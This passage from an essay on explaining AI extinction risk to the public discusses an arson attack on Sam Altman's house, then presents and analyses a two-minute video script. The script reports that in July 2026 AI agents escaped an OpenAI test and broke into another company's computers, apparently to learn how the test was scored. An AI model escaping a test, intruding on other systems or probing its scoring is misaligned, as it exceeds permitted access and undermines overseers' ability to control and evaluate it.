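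Fear can also lead to violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. One attack can't show whether outreach makes violence more or less likely. But a speaker who tells people they may all die should also tell them that violence is wrong and what they can lawfully do instead.

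### A two-minute video

Suppose the only thing a viewer has heard about extinction from AI is that the companies invented the risk to sell their products. The script below is a little under 300 words and takes about two minutes to say. The presenter is a retired nurse who believes every word.

> I've never worked for an AI company, and I'm worried that AI could cause human extinction. You've probably heard that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, and some of them may gain from that talk. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. He has put the chance that AI wipes us out at 10 to 20 percent. Others who study this put it close to zero or above 90 percent, and I can't tell you who is right. The companies are trying to build machines that are smarter than people,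 and nobody knows how to make sure those machines would do what we want. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's computers. They seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, not to take over the world. But OpenAI didn't mean it to happen, and the next agents will be more capable. If AI helps to cure diseases, going slower means that some people will wait longer for a cure, and some may die waiting. I still think that's better than risking everyone's life. So before a company builds a more powerful AI, people who don't work there should check whether anyone can control it. If they can't tell, the company should wait, and it could be a long wait. If you agree, you could ask the people who want your vote whether they do too.

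The video starts with the marketing claim because this viewer would otherwise use it to dismiss the rest. It concedes the part that may be true, then cites Hinton, whose warnings the claim doesn't explain. A different opening would be better for a viewer who has never heard the claim, since this one spends its first ten seconds on an objection he doesn't have.

The script gives lower and higher estimates alongside Hinton's so that viewers don't anchor on his, though some will wrongly assume that each estimate has equally many supporters. The Hugging Face story shows that the problem is real, and the sentence about the scoring keeps the viewer from picturing an army of robots. Kross would finish by naming a detail that might be wrong, but this script states the uncertainty in the middle and finishes with the request so that the viewer has something to do.

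The request concerns building AI rather than releasing it, because a company could comply with a limit on release by keeping a dangerous system to itself. It mentions the long wait because a viewer who agreed to a quick inspection and got a ten-year halt would feel cheated. The script leaves out billionaires, data centres and Trump because mentioning any of them would please some viewers but show the others which party the nurse votes for.

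Two minutes may be too short, since longer items seem to persuade more. Before paying to show the video to millions, its makers should show it to a few hundred people who believe the marketing claim, wait a month, and ask them what the danger is supposed to be. If most describe a robot that hates people, they should rewrite the script.
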